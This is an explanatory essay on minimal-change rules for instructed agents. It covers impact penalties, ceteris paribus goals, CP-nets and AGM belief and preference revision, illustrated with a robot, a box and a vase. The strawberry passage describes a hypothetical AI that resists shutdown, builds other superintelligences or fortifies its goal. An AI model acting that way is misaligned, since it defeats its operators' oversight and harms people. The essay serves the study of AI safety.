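# Minimal-change rules for agents that receive new instructions

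## What a minimal-change rule is

A minimal-change rule tells an agent to carry out an instruction while keeping everything else as close as possible to how it was. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a piece of software. The usual example used to motivate such a rule is a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water standing on the shortest path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that the robot will probably knock the vase over if it earns reward only for moving the box.

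The robot is working as designed when this happens. The instruction did not mention the vase, so the robot gave it no weight when choosing a path, and even a tiny saving of time was enough reason to knock it over. A penalty for breaking vases would not stop the robot from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every disruption of this kind in advance. They pointed out that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others. The designer should have written something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible". A side effect is a change to the world that carrying out the instruction did not require, such as a wet floor when the task was to move a box.

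For the robot, the rule would be to move the box and otherwise leave the room as it found it. The vase would have survived under this rule, provided the robot had a way around it.

### Three meanings of "everything else"

The difficulty is in the word "otherwise". People who write about minimal change have had three different things in mind.

A minimal-change rule can preserve the agent's standing goals, the instructions and aims it already holds when a new instruction arrives. Suppose a robot has orders to recharge every night and to keep the doorway clear. When someone asks it to move a box, it should keep following both orders, and drop the doorway order only if the box will fit nowhere else.

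"Everything else" can also mean the instructor's other preferences. A person who asks for the box on the far side prefers it there to here, other things being equal (*ceteris paribus*). They are comparing two outcomes that differ only in where the box stands, so the robot can't tell from the request whether they would prefer a moved box and a broken vase to an unmoved box and a whole one. On this reading, a minimal-change rule limits the change in what the robot believes the person wants.

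Or it can mean the rest of the world: the vase, the floor, the socket, the other people in the room.

The vase example shows how much these rules differ. None of the robot's standing goals concerns vases, so an agent that protects only those goals can smash the vase and still comply in full. An agent that reads the request *ceteris paribus* can't tell from it whether smashing the vase is allowed. It lacks the comparison it needs, so it has to ask or guess. Only a rule about the world protects the vase directly, even if the instructor hates the vase and would be glad to be rid of it. The same rule can conflict with a standing order to clean the floor every night, because the dirt is also part of the state that the rule protects.

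Each meaning has its own history. In the 1980s, logicians and philosophers studying belief revision asked how a reasoner should accept a new fact that contradicts its beliefs while giving up as few of them as possible. The same question applies to goals. The reading of a goal as a *ceteris paribus* preference dates from 1991. Concern with limiting an agent's effects on the rest of the world came later, from worries about very powerful AI. In the early 2010s, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong posted a series of ideas on "reduced impact". *The mathematics of reduced impact* started from the idea that if an AI has little impact, knowing its goal should not matter much for predicting the future. About a year later, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* described an imaginary AI that would maximise U − R, where U rewarded it for building a paperclip and R was a penalty that grew with the difference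 between the future in which the AI got to act and the future in which it did not. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credited earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents" and used cleaning robots to present the problem as one that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on.

### Why the idea attracts people

A complete account of what people value would also have saved the vase. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, point out that a reward function that left nothing out would already weigh every side effect correctly. Nobody has such a function, and minimal change is appealing because it seems to need much less. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, presented it as an alternative to searching for goals that stay safe when a very powerful AI pursues them. A crude goal may be enough if the AI will not change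 the world much.

There are several arguments that this is the easier problem. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives one of them. If the world is described as a very long list of variables, deciding which ones matter is complicated and depends on human values, but "disturb fewer of them" might have a simple core that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training. A list of forbidden disturbances also goes out of date, because an AI that gains new abilities can affect things that no one thought to list.

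Amodei and colleagues added that side effects are probably bad on average, because the present state of a room or a city partly reflects what people have already arranged to their liking, and a random disturbance is more likely to spoil that than to improve it. They also argued that side effects are similar across tasks. For example, neither a painting robot nor a cleaning robot should knock over the furniture, so a solution for one might carry over to the other.

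Naiff and Goel argue that people agree more about impact than about value. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would agree that invading Poland has a large impact, but not that it is a good idea. Where people disagree about an action's impact, the designer can use the highest estimate. Overestimating impact makes the agent less useful, but that is usually better than making it dangerous.

How much of this is true depends on whether the simple core exists, and so far people only hope that it does. Even according to the Arbital entry, nobody yet knows how to state it compactly. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind who has designed several impact measures, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. If she is right, the strong version of the promise is false, because designers cannot skip the question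 of what people care about. Naiff and Goel defend the weaker version, that designers need to answer only part of that question, and her doubt does not apply to it.

### The strawberry task

The problem also arises when the agent is extremely capable, though the vase makes it look like one of clumsiness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a thought experiment about such an agent in MIRI's podcast transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, and they have to be identical down to the cellular level, but not the molecular level.

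Yudkowsky chose the task because it is physically possible but beyond existing biotechnology, so the AI has to invent new biotechnology. The task raises no moral dilemma, yet he estimated that getting the strawberries onto the plate "without destroying the universe" would be 90% of the work of aligning an AI, if not 99%, because there are too many convenient ways to do it that nobody would want. The AI could build other superintelligent systems to help, prevent people from shutting it down, or build giant fortresses around the strawberries to make success as nearly certain as possible.

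The robot breaks the vase because that is the quicker way to finish, but the AI builds fortresses because a bare goal never counts as finished while there is any chance that the strawberries are not on the plate.

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares states the task with the relevant requirement that the AI do nothing else after placing the two strawberries on the plate. He treats each part as a test. Copying cells requires a capable AI. Getting strawberries, and not some other product, shows that people can direct it. Doing nothing else shows either that it is corrigible, meaning roughly that it does not resist correction or shutdown by its operators, or that it has a very fine grasp of what people mean by inaction.

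No agent could obey "do nothing else" exactly. Making strawberries takes matter and energy from somewhere, and according to the Arbital entry, even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on distant atoms. So the rule can only require the agent to change as little else as possible, which means there must be a way to measure change.

### States, rewards and values

Most attempts to measure it use terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

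A state, written *s*, is a description of the world at one moment. For the robot, it might include where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent takes an action, *a*, and the world moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function, *r*, assigns a number to each step. In this example, the robot receives 10 for the step when it delivers the box and 0 for every other step.

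The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward by γ once for every step it has to wait. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies three steps away is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 7.29 now, and the same reward five steps away is worth 5.90. This discounting is why the robot hurries. In an example on the forum LessWrong, much like the box and the vase, an agent with a discounted reward for crossing a room makes a huge mess as it sprints to the other side.

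The value function, *V*(*s*), is the largest discounted total that the agent can expect to collect starting from state *s*. It measures how well the agent can achieve a goal from that state. If the short path takes three steps, the robot's value is 7.29 at the start and 9 one step from the end. If locked doors block every route, the value is 0. Each goal has its own value function, and one event can affect them differently. Breaking a vase doesn't change the value for moving boxes, but it reduces the value for arranging flowers in that vase to 0.

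### The penalised reward

The general form of a minimal-change rule for the world replaces the reward *r* at each step with

*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *b*)

Here *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, the state of the world the designer compares it with. The deviation measure, *d*, turns their difference into a number. The weight β, which is zero or more, sets how much that number counts against the reward. The whole subtracted term is the impact penalty, which some writers call an "impact regularizer". Naiff and Goel write the same trade-off for a whole task as *V* − μ*P*, where *P* is the penalty and μ is its weight. They find it in four of the proposals they review.

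To apply the formula to the vase example, suppose the short path takes three steps and breaks the vase, while the longer path takes five and leaves it intact. Let the baseline be the room's initial state, and let *d* be the number of objects that differ from it. For simplicity, suppose the robot incurs the penalty only once, on delivery. The short path then changes two objects, the box and the vase, and is worth 0.729 × (10 − 2β). The longer path changes only the box and is worth 0.590 × (10 − β), and staying put is worth 0.

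| β | Short path, vase broken | Way round, vase whole | Staying put | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.29 | 5.90 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 1 | 5.83 | 5.31 | 0 | breaks the vase |
| 3 | 2.92 | 4.13 | 0 | goes round |
| 12 | −10.21 | −1.18 | 0 | nothing |

The robot switches from breaking the vase to going around it at a β of about 1.6, and above 10 it stops working altogether. It stops because the penalty applies to moving the box as well as to breaking the vase, since this *d* doesn't distinguish the change the instructor asked for from any other change.

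The formula leaves three choices open, all of which the example settled implicitly. The baseline was harmless only because nothing in the room moves unless the robot moves it. Amodei and colleagues called a comparison with the starting state "very naive", since an agent with that penalty would resist change from every other source, including nature and other people. They suggested comparing with the future that would follow if the robot stood still, but noted that standing still is not always passive, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying something heavy may do damage.

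The deviation measure counted a broken vase and a moved box as equal, though most vase owners would consider the broken vase worse. How the designer describes the state matters as much as the arithmetic. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which is unchanging if the state is described as "the fan is on" but constantly changing if the description includes the position of each blade.

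The remaining choice is the value of β. Naiff and Goel describe a cautious method, which starts with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lowers it until the agent does the job. This works in the example, where β comes down from 12 and the robot first moves when β drops below 10, going round the vase. But the method needs a usable range between "safe and ineffective" and "harmful and effective", and Naiff and Goel see no guarantee that this range exists or that it stays the same once someone has found it. The people lowering β may also misjudge how safe a value is, because some of the harm may arrive late, and the agent may be able to foresee it when they cannot.

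## Reading an instruction as a preference with other things equal

The *ceteris paribus* reading treats an instruction as information about the person who gives it. On this reading, "bring about p", where p is any statement about the world, means only that the instructor prefers p to not-p when everything else is the same.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, gave this reading a precise form. Planning programs at the time treated a goal as a test that a state of the world either passes or fails. Such a test can't help a program choose between two plans that both pass, or decide what to do when no plan passes. Adopting a goal usually involves some commitment to pursuing it, but Wellman and Doyle set that aside and covered only how desirable the goal is.

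### Von Wright's logic of preference

Logicians had studied comparisons of this kind for decades. In *The Logic of Preference* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright tried to work out which statements about preferences follow from which others. One difficulty is that the options in such statements often overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers having a dog to having a cat, though they could have both. Von Wright interpreted preferring p to q as preferring p without q to q without p, so this person prefers having only a dog to having only a cat.

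Another of his rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) calls "amplification", introduces the *ceteris paribus* condition. If someone prefers p to q, and r is any statement that appears in neither, then they prefer "p and r" to "q and r", and "p and not-r" to "q and not-r". The preference must hold whether or not r is true, as long as r is the same on both sides.

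In the vase example, someone who wants the box moved must prefer outcomes where the box is moved to outcomes where it isn't, provided the vase is whole in both or broken in both. This preference doesn't rank two outcomes if the vase is whole in one and broken in the other, which is why the request alone could not settle whether the robot may break the vase.

Ordinary speech works in much the same way. Hansson (2001), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife, when they were choosing a living-room table, that a round table is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that any round table is better than any square one.

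### Why the condition is necessary

Without the *ceteris paribus* condition, "bring about p" would mean that every outcome with p is at least as good as every outcome without it. Wellman and Doyle reject this reading with the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good the bananas are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of those outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas.

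The unconditional version fails more badly when there are two goals. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, use the example of someone who wants high pay and short hours. A well-paid job with long hours must be at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, because every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one. But the badly paid job must also be at least as good as the well-paid one, because every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. So the two jobs are equally good, however much the person cares about pay relative to hours.

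Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved the general result, which they called "No tradeoffs". If several independent goals all have the unconditional meaning, there are at most three grades of outcome: those that achieve all the goals, some of them, or none. An outcome that achieves nine goals out of ten is no better than one that achieves a single goal. The *ceteris paribus* condition lets the person rank these partial successes in any way that respects each goal taken separately. It does not settle how an agent should act when its goals conflict.

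### Goals and framings

Wellman and Doyle's definitions start from a set of outcomes, Ω. An outcome might be the state of the world after a plan has run, or the whole history of the world over the agent's lifetime. The set must be detailed enough to distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and might affect. A preference order, ≽, ranks the outcomes, and ω ≽ ω′ means that ω is at least as good as ω′. The order covers every pair of outcomes and is transitive, so if ω ≽ ω′ and ω′ ≽ ω″, then ω ≽ ω″.

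Holding other things equal requires outcomes to have parts, and so far they have none. A framing supplies the parts by describing each outcome with a list of attributes, so that no two outcomes share a description. Formally, it is a one-to-one map from Ω into a product of attribute sets, A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ. A framing is exact if every combination of attribute values describes some outcome. A framing of tables by shape and price is not exact if no round table costs 300 dollars.

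To ask whether a proposition γ is a goal, Wellman and Doyle use a framing that has γ as one of its attributes. They call the other attributes the residual, and *b* stands here for a particular set of values for them. The definitions are then:

- γ is a goal in a framing if (γ, *b*) ≽ (¬γ, *b*) for every *b* for which both combinations describe outcomes. The sign ¬ means "not".
- γ is a strict goal in a framing if γ is a goal in it and ¬γ is not.

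Achieving a goal may make no difference in some circumstances, but it never makes things worse while the residual stays fixed. If the goal is strict, achieving it makes things better for at least one *b*.

For the box and the vase, suppose the instructor values the four outcomes like this:

| | Vase whole | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved | 10 | 3 |
| Box not moved | 8 | 1 |

With the box and the vase as the two attributes, moving the box is a strict goal, worth 2 points in each column. Keeping the vase whole is also a strict goal, worth 7 points in each row.

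### The raincoat example

Whether something is a goal can depend on the framing. Wellman and Doyle show this with three propositions: *p* is that the speaker is wearing a raincoat, *q* is that the speaker is outside in the rain, and *r* is that the speaker's dog has no fleas. Other things being equal, the speaker prefers that the dog have no fleas and prefers not to be out in the rain. They prefer to wear the raincoat when they are out in the rain and not to wear it otherwise.

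The obvious framing has *p*, *q* and *r* as its attributes, and it is exact because all eight combinations are possible. Being out of the rain is a goal, and so is having a dog without fleas. The test for the raincoat changes only *p* and holds *q* and *r* fixed. Wearing the coat is better in the rain but worse out of it, so neither wearing it nor going without it is a goal.

Now describe the same eight outcomes with different attributes: *p*, *r*, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain", and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". Leaving out the dog, whose fleas make no difference here, the descriptions are:

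| Outcome | Raincoat on | Raincoat on, not in the rain | Raincoat off, not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat, in the rain | yes | no | no |
| No coat, in the rain | no | no | no |
| Coat, out of the rain | yes | yes | no |
| No coat, out of the rain | no | no | yes |

This framing is legitimate because each row is different. Testing the raincoat requires two rows that differ in the "raincoat on" column and match in the other two, and only the two rows in the rain meet that condition. A person who is out of the rain can't put the coat on without also changing the other columns, so that comparison no longer holds other things equal. The only remaining comparison favours the coat, so wearing a raincoat is now a strict goal.

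The trick also works in the other direction. If we replace "not in the rain" with "in the rain" in the last two columns, only the rows out of the rain still match. Going without a raincoat then becomes the strict goal, although the person's preferences have stayed the same throughout.

Wellman and Doyle prove that this problem arises whenever a preference depends on circumstances, because the choice of attributes can then turn the preference into a goal or into the opposite goal. If neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal in some framing, then either γ makes no difference to preference in any framing, or γ is a strict goal in one framing and ¬γ is a strict goal in another. Neither framing needs a redundant attribute, meaning one whose value always follows from the others, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by deleting redundant attributes.

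They also offer the reassurance that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing, but this is too strong. It holds when the new framing only splits the groups of outcomes that the old one held equal, as the raincoat framings do, but a new framing can also regroup the outcomes. In the box example, suppose we keep "the box is moved" and replace the vase attribute with "the box is moved and the vase is whole, or neither". This framing is also exact. Holding the new attribute fixed at "no" means comparing a moved box and a broken vase, worth 3, with an unmoved box and a whole vase, worth 8, so moving the box is no longer a goal. The definition allows such an attribute, though nobody would choose it by hand.

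"Other things equal" has no meaning until someone decides what the other things are. The designer of an impact penalty faces the same choice when deciding which features of the world to count.

### What the reading leaves undecided

Wellman and Doyle define what an agent with a sensible framing and a list of goals may conclude from the goals alone. One outcome is "goal-preferred" to another if they have the same residual and the first achieves every goal that the second achieves. In an exact framing, these are the only rankings that hold under every preference order consistent with the goals, so the agent would be guessing if it ranked outcomes any other way.

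This is why the reading does not protect the vase. If moving the box is the robot's only goal, the vase is part of the residual, so the short path and the longer path around the vase have different residuals and the robot can't rank them. If it chooses the faster option in such cases, it breaks the vase.

Real plans almost always differ in something besides the goal, such as the time they take or the electricity they use. The more detail the framing includes, the fewer pairs of plans match in everything except the goal. Wellman and Doyle accept this and conclude that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action. A planner also needs information such as how strongly the person prefers one goal to another.

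Achieving a goal can even leave the person worse off. In the box example, moving the box is a goal in the ordinary framing, but if the robot starts with a whole vase and takes the short path, the value drops from 8 to 3. Wellman and Doyle make this point using expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. A goal may have bad consequences through its connections with other attributes. If the short path broke the vase only sometimes, moving the box that way would be worth 10 when the vase survived and 3 when it broke. The robot should leave the box alone if the chance of breakage is above 2 in 7, but the request doesn't contain the numbers needed to calculate this.

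Planning programs often split a goal into parts, which is unsafe on the *ceteris paribus* reading. Suppose someone asks a robot to carry a pair of stereo speakers to another room. They most want both speakers in the new room. Their second choice is leaving both in the old room, their third is moving only the left one, and their last is moving only the right one. Moving both is a goal, but moving the left speaker is not, because if the right one stays behind, they would rather the left one stayed too. The same is true of moving the right speaker. A robot that treats moving each speaker as a separate goal might move one, find the other too heavy, and count the job as half done, even though the person would rather it had moved neither.

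Doyle and colleagues use an abstract form of this ordering to show that "p and q" can be desirable when neither p nor q is. They warn that a planner that splits goals anyway either risks acting against its original preferences or adds unstated assumptions that change them.

### Conditions and deeper goals

Wellman and Doyle suggest several ways to repair the raincoat goal. The speaker can put the condition inside the goal, so that it becomes "either I am not in the rain or I am wearing a raincoat". They can also state it as a conditional goal, which applies only to outcomes in which they are out in the rain. Among those outcomes, wearing the raincoat is a goal in the ordinary framing. Or they can replace the goal with a more fundamental one, "I am dry", which explains why the raincoat is welcome in the rain and pointless elsewhere.

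All of these repairs require more from the instructor than the original request. A conditional goal requires them to foresee which conditions matter, and a fundamental one requires them to say why they want what they asked for. Wellman and Doyle mention the repairs only briefly.

### Choosing which outcomes to compare

Hansson chooses the comparisons directly. His article *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) starts from "contextually complete" alternatives, which specify everything under consideration but do not describe a whole possible world. In the table example, these might be the tables in the shop, described by shape, height, wood, finish and price.

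Comparing "round" with "square" starts with every pair of one round table and one square table. A function selects the pairs that are relevant to the comparison. Round is at least as good as square if, in every selected pair, the round table is at least as good as the square one. Hansson suggests that the function could select pairs by how similar the two tables are.

Similarity helps when exact equality leaves nothing to compare. If every table in the shop has a different price and the framing includes price, no round table matches a square one on the residual. Being round and not being round then both count as goals, because no comparison counts against either, but neither is a strict goal. With similarity, a round oak table can be compared with a square oak table that costs slightly more.

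The drawback is that someone has to decide how similar two things are. Compared with a given table, one table might have nearly the same price but a different wood, while another has the same wood but a different price. Doyle and colleagues describe a related variant that compares outcomes that make p true or false while changing as few other facts as possible. Minimal change is therefore part of what "other things equal" means in this variant, which they liken to the similarity orders in theories of belief revision.

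### An explicit list of what stays equal

Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2008), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, put the list of things held equal into the language of the logic as a set of statements, Γ (capital gamma). Two possible worlds are equivalent if they agree on every statement in Γ, and only equivalent worlds are compared. The basic formula ⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true in a world if some world, possibly the same one, agrees with it on everything in Γ, is at least as good, and makes φ true.

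In their example, someone prefers a raincoat to an umbrella whether or not they have their boots, but prefers an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without them. If Γ is empty, the second comparison counts and refutes the claim that they prefer the raincoat. If Γ contains "I have my boots", that comparison is excluded because the two options differ on whether the person has boots, and the preference for the raincoat holds.

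When Γ is a finite list, the new notation adds no expressive power. A list of n statements divides the worlds into at most 2ⁿ groups, and a longer formula without Γ can cover each group separately. The notation does make clear what the speaker is holding equal. An unlimited "everything else" is harder to handle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic, finding a complete set of axioms for arbitrary infinite lists is still an open problem.

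Liu (2013), in *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference*, argues that an unranked list of considerations is too simple. In her example, Bob is choosing between a cheap hotel and one closer to his workshop. He prefers the cheap one because he considers cost more important than distance. When his doctor tells him to avoid walking, his preference reverses, although he is still considering the same two things. Liu therefore ranks the considerations by priority, so that a change in the ranking can change the preference.

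### CP-nets

Computer scientists use a more compact representation called a conditional preference network, or CP-net. It is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another if preferences about the second depend on the value of the first. Each node has a table that ranks its variable's values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

The raincoat example needs three variables: rain, coat and fleas. There is one arrow, from rain to coat, and the tables contain four lines:

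- Out of the rain is better than in the rain.
- No fleas is better than fleas.
- In the rain, a coat is better than no coat.
- Out of the rain, no coat is better than a coat.

Each line compares outcomes that differ in only one variable, but a chain of these comparisons can rank outcomes that differ in more than one. Suppose the dog has no fleas. Being out of the rain without a coat is better than being out of the rain with a coat, which is better than being in the rain with a coat. So the first outcome is better than the last, even though they differ in both rain and coat.

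The best outcome can be found by giving each variable that depends on nothing else its best value, then following the arrows and giving each later variable its best value in light of those already set. In this example, the result is no rain, no fleas and no coat. The space saved by stating preferences this way grows quickly with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables produce more than a million outcomes, but if each depends on at most two others, 80 lines are enough to state the preferences.

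Some pairs of outcomes remain unranked. For example, the person could be in the rain with a coat and a dog without fleas, or out of the rain with no coat and a dog with fleas. No chain of improvements leads from either outcome to the other, because the four lines don't show how much the person minds fleas compared with rain.

An instructor can use a CP-net to protect the vase by adding it as a variable and ranking "whole" above "broken". The robot then prefers the path around the vase to the short path, as long as the two differ in nothing else. If speed is also a variable, with "fast" above "slow", the robot can't rank the two paths, because the short one is faster but breaks the vase.

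### Equal or normal

People also use *ceteris paribus* to mean "other things being normal". Van Benthem and colleagues distinguish this from "other things being equal" with the example of someone who prefers red wine to white, but wants white with fish. If "normal" means a meal without fish, the preference for red holds under normal conditions, and fish is an exception. If the phrase means "other things being equal", the food must be the same in both outcomes, but it may be fish. The preference then fails, because this person prefers white with fish.

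If only the red wine is poisoned, the two glasses differ in more than colour, so the comparison does not count when other things have to be equal. The equality reading excludes comparisons between outcomes that differ in other ways, but it still applies in unusual circumstances that both outcomes share.

Van Benthem and colleagues loosely describe the equality reading as a combination of normality readings, since the preference must hold in normal circumstances and in all others. This makes the equality reading much harder to satisfy. Someone who asks for a box to be moved may not want it moved if a child has fallen asleep inside. On the equality reading, that one case means that moving the box was never a goal, at least in a framing that mentions the child. On the normality reading, moving the box is still a goal, and the sleeping child is an exception.

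But the normality reading needs an account of what is normal, and van Benthem and colleagues point out that the logic doesn't provide one. The reading also leaves open what to do in abnormal cases. If the instructor was picturing an empty floor, a vase in the robot's way is an exception, and the robot has no instruction for it.

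## Fitting a new instruction into the goals an agent already has

The *ceteris paribus* reading deals with one request at a time, but an agent usually has other orders when a request arrives. The robot might already have orders to recharge every night and keep the doorway clear when it is told to move a box to the far side of the room. If the only free floor there is in the doorway, it can't follow all three instructions.

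Revision is the problem of adding a new item to a set and keeping the set consistent while losing as little as possible. Logicians have studied it mainly for beliefs. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, starts with a database of four facts: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. Together they imply that the bird is white. If it turns out to be black, at least one of the four must be removed. Removing any one of them would restore consistency, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to remove.

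### The AGM postulates

The standard theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which contains everything that follows logically from its members. If K contains "the box is red", it also contains "the box is red or the cat is asleep". Nobody reasons this thoroughly, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what the agent is committed to believing.

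There are three operations on K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it has to so that the result is consistent.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first removes the opposite of the new item and then adds the item itself, so K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for it, in which Cn(A) stands for everything that follows from A:

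| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The new item gets in. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing else gets in, apart from what follows from the new item and the old set. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new item contradicts nothing, the agent gives nothing up. |
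| Consistency | K ∗ p is consistent if p is | The result contains no contradiction unless the new item is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the new item makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates cover a new item with two parts, p and q. Together, they require that if q is compatible with K ∗ p, revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q.

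For the robot, let K contain its standing goals and the relevant facts. K includes the sentences "the doorway stays clear" and "if the box goes to the far side, it blocks the doorway". Together they imply that the box does not go to the far side, which contradicts the owner's new request. Success requires the robot to accept the request, and Consistency requires it to drop one of the two sentences. If there had been free floor elsewhere, the request would not have contradicted K, and Vacuity would have required the robot to keep every order it had.

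The postulates don't require the robot to drop the order and keep the fact. It could satisfy all of them by deciding instead that the box won't block the doorway.

### Entrenchment

In AGM, the agent makes this choice with a ranking. To give up a sentence p, the agent considers the "remainders", the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. One remainder might keep the order about the doorway and lose the fact about the box, while another does the reverse. The agent selects the highest-ranked remainders and keeps only the sentences they all share.

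Gärdenfors proposed that the selection should follow what he called epistemic entrenchment. A sentence is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and the agent gives up the least entrenched sentences first. For example, a law of nature should usually be more entrenched than a single observation because it explains more. The notation p < q means that p is less entrenched than q. When the agent gives up p, it keeps another sentence q from K if and only if p < (p or q), unless p is a logical truth, which it can't give up. Roughly, this condition means that the agent would still expect q to be true if p were false.

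The ranking has to obey some rules. For example, if p implies q, then p can't be more entrenched than q, because an agent that gives up q has to give up p as well. But these rules leave most of the ranking open, so an agent can follow AGM perfectly with a foolish ranking. The robot's designer would presumably put facts above orders, to rule out wishful thinking, and give recharging priority over the doorway.

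### The repeal of legal rules

AGM theory has roots in work on commands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in norms. Alchourrón and Makinson published studies of changes in legal codes in 1981 and 1982, before they began working with Gärdenfors.

Repeal raises the same problem as the black swan. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park, and another of its rules counts bicycles as vehicles. If the council wants to allow bicycles in the park, it has no single rule to strike out, because the ban on bicycles follows from the two rules together. It can weaken the rule about vehicles or change the definition, and the decision to allow bicycles doesn't determine which.

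People who later applied AGM to law found that it needed extensive changes, although this history might suggest that it suits instructions especially well. For instance, Governatori and Rotolo added an explicit representation of time to their model of legislation so that it could handle retroactive changes. Maranhão et al. (2022) survey the criticisms and combine AGM with a different logic, which lets them separate norms from obligations. For example, the rule "if it rains, close the windows" is in force even on dry days, but it creates an obligation only when it rains.

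### Reordering four tasks

Instructions often change an agent's priorities without adding or removing a goal. These changes are hard to make in isolation. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of Lane, who prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees. If she comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she also has to change one of her other two preferences, or the three will form a cycle.

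Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, work out how to make such a change. They start with a complete ranking and a new preference that the agent must accept. In one of their examples, the ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the new preference puts 3 before 1. Suppose task 1 is sweeping the floor, 2 is mopping it, 3 is moving the box and 4 is locking up. The owner tells the robot to move the box before sweeping.

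The old ranking contains three direct comparisons, between tasks that are next to each other: 1 before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 4. The rest, such as 1 before 3, follow from these. If the robot simply adds "3 before 1", it gets a circle in which 1 comes before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 1. Haret and Wallner's procedure avoids this in two steps:

1. Begin with the new preference and add every old comparison that is not part of a circle. Nothing disputes that task 4 comes last, so it stays last.
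2. Go through the disputed direct comparisons from the highest-ranked to the lowest. Add each one unless it would complete a circle. Comparisons with equal rank go in together or not at all.

The disputed comparisons are "1 before 2" and "2 before 3", and the robot can't keep both.

| Higher-ranked comparison | New order | Direct comparison given up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 before 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 | 2 before 3 |
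| 2 before 3 | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 1 before 2 |
| neither (a tie) | 3 before 1, both before 4, and 2 anywhere before 4 | both |

The first two results each give up one direct comparison, and each reverses two of the six pairs of tasks. They therefore tie under a rule that only minimizes change, though one is much more sensible. With 3, 1, 2, 4 the robot moves the box, sweeps, mops and locks up. With 2, 3, 1, 4 it mops the floor before sweeping it. A person would choose the first order because sweeping before mopping serves a purpose. To make the same choice, the robot needs that information as a ranking of the comparisons.

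Haret and Wallner want the agent's choices to be coherent, but they do not try to say which ranking of the direct comparisons is right. Their main theorem is that any method satisfying their four postulates behaves as if it followed some such ranking, provided the new preferences fit together in a certain way.

The proviso excludes cases like the following. Suppose "1 before 2" ranks highest, then "2 before 3", then "3 before 4". If the owner asks for 4 before 1, the robot keeps the top two comparisons and gets 4, 1, 2, 3. If she asks for both 4 before 1 and 3 before 1 at the same time, the robot must drop "2 before 3", which lets it keep the lowest-ranked comparison, "3 before 4". The result is 3, 4, 1, 2.

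### Keeping a goal until the requester cancels it

Haret and Wallner assume that new preferences come from an authoritative source. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque assume nearly the opposite in *Goal Change*. Their agent adopts a requested goal only if it has no conflicting goal, and keeps the requested goal until the requester cancels it.

One approach represents the agent's goals as a set of possible futures, the ones in which it gets everything it wants. A request removes the futures in which it isn't fulfilled. For example, after a request to move the box, only futures in which the box moves remain. If a request would fail in every remaining future that the agent considers possible, the agent ignores it. Accepting it would leave no futures, and since any statement is trivially true of every member of an empty set, the agent would then want everything.

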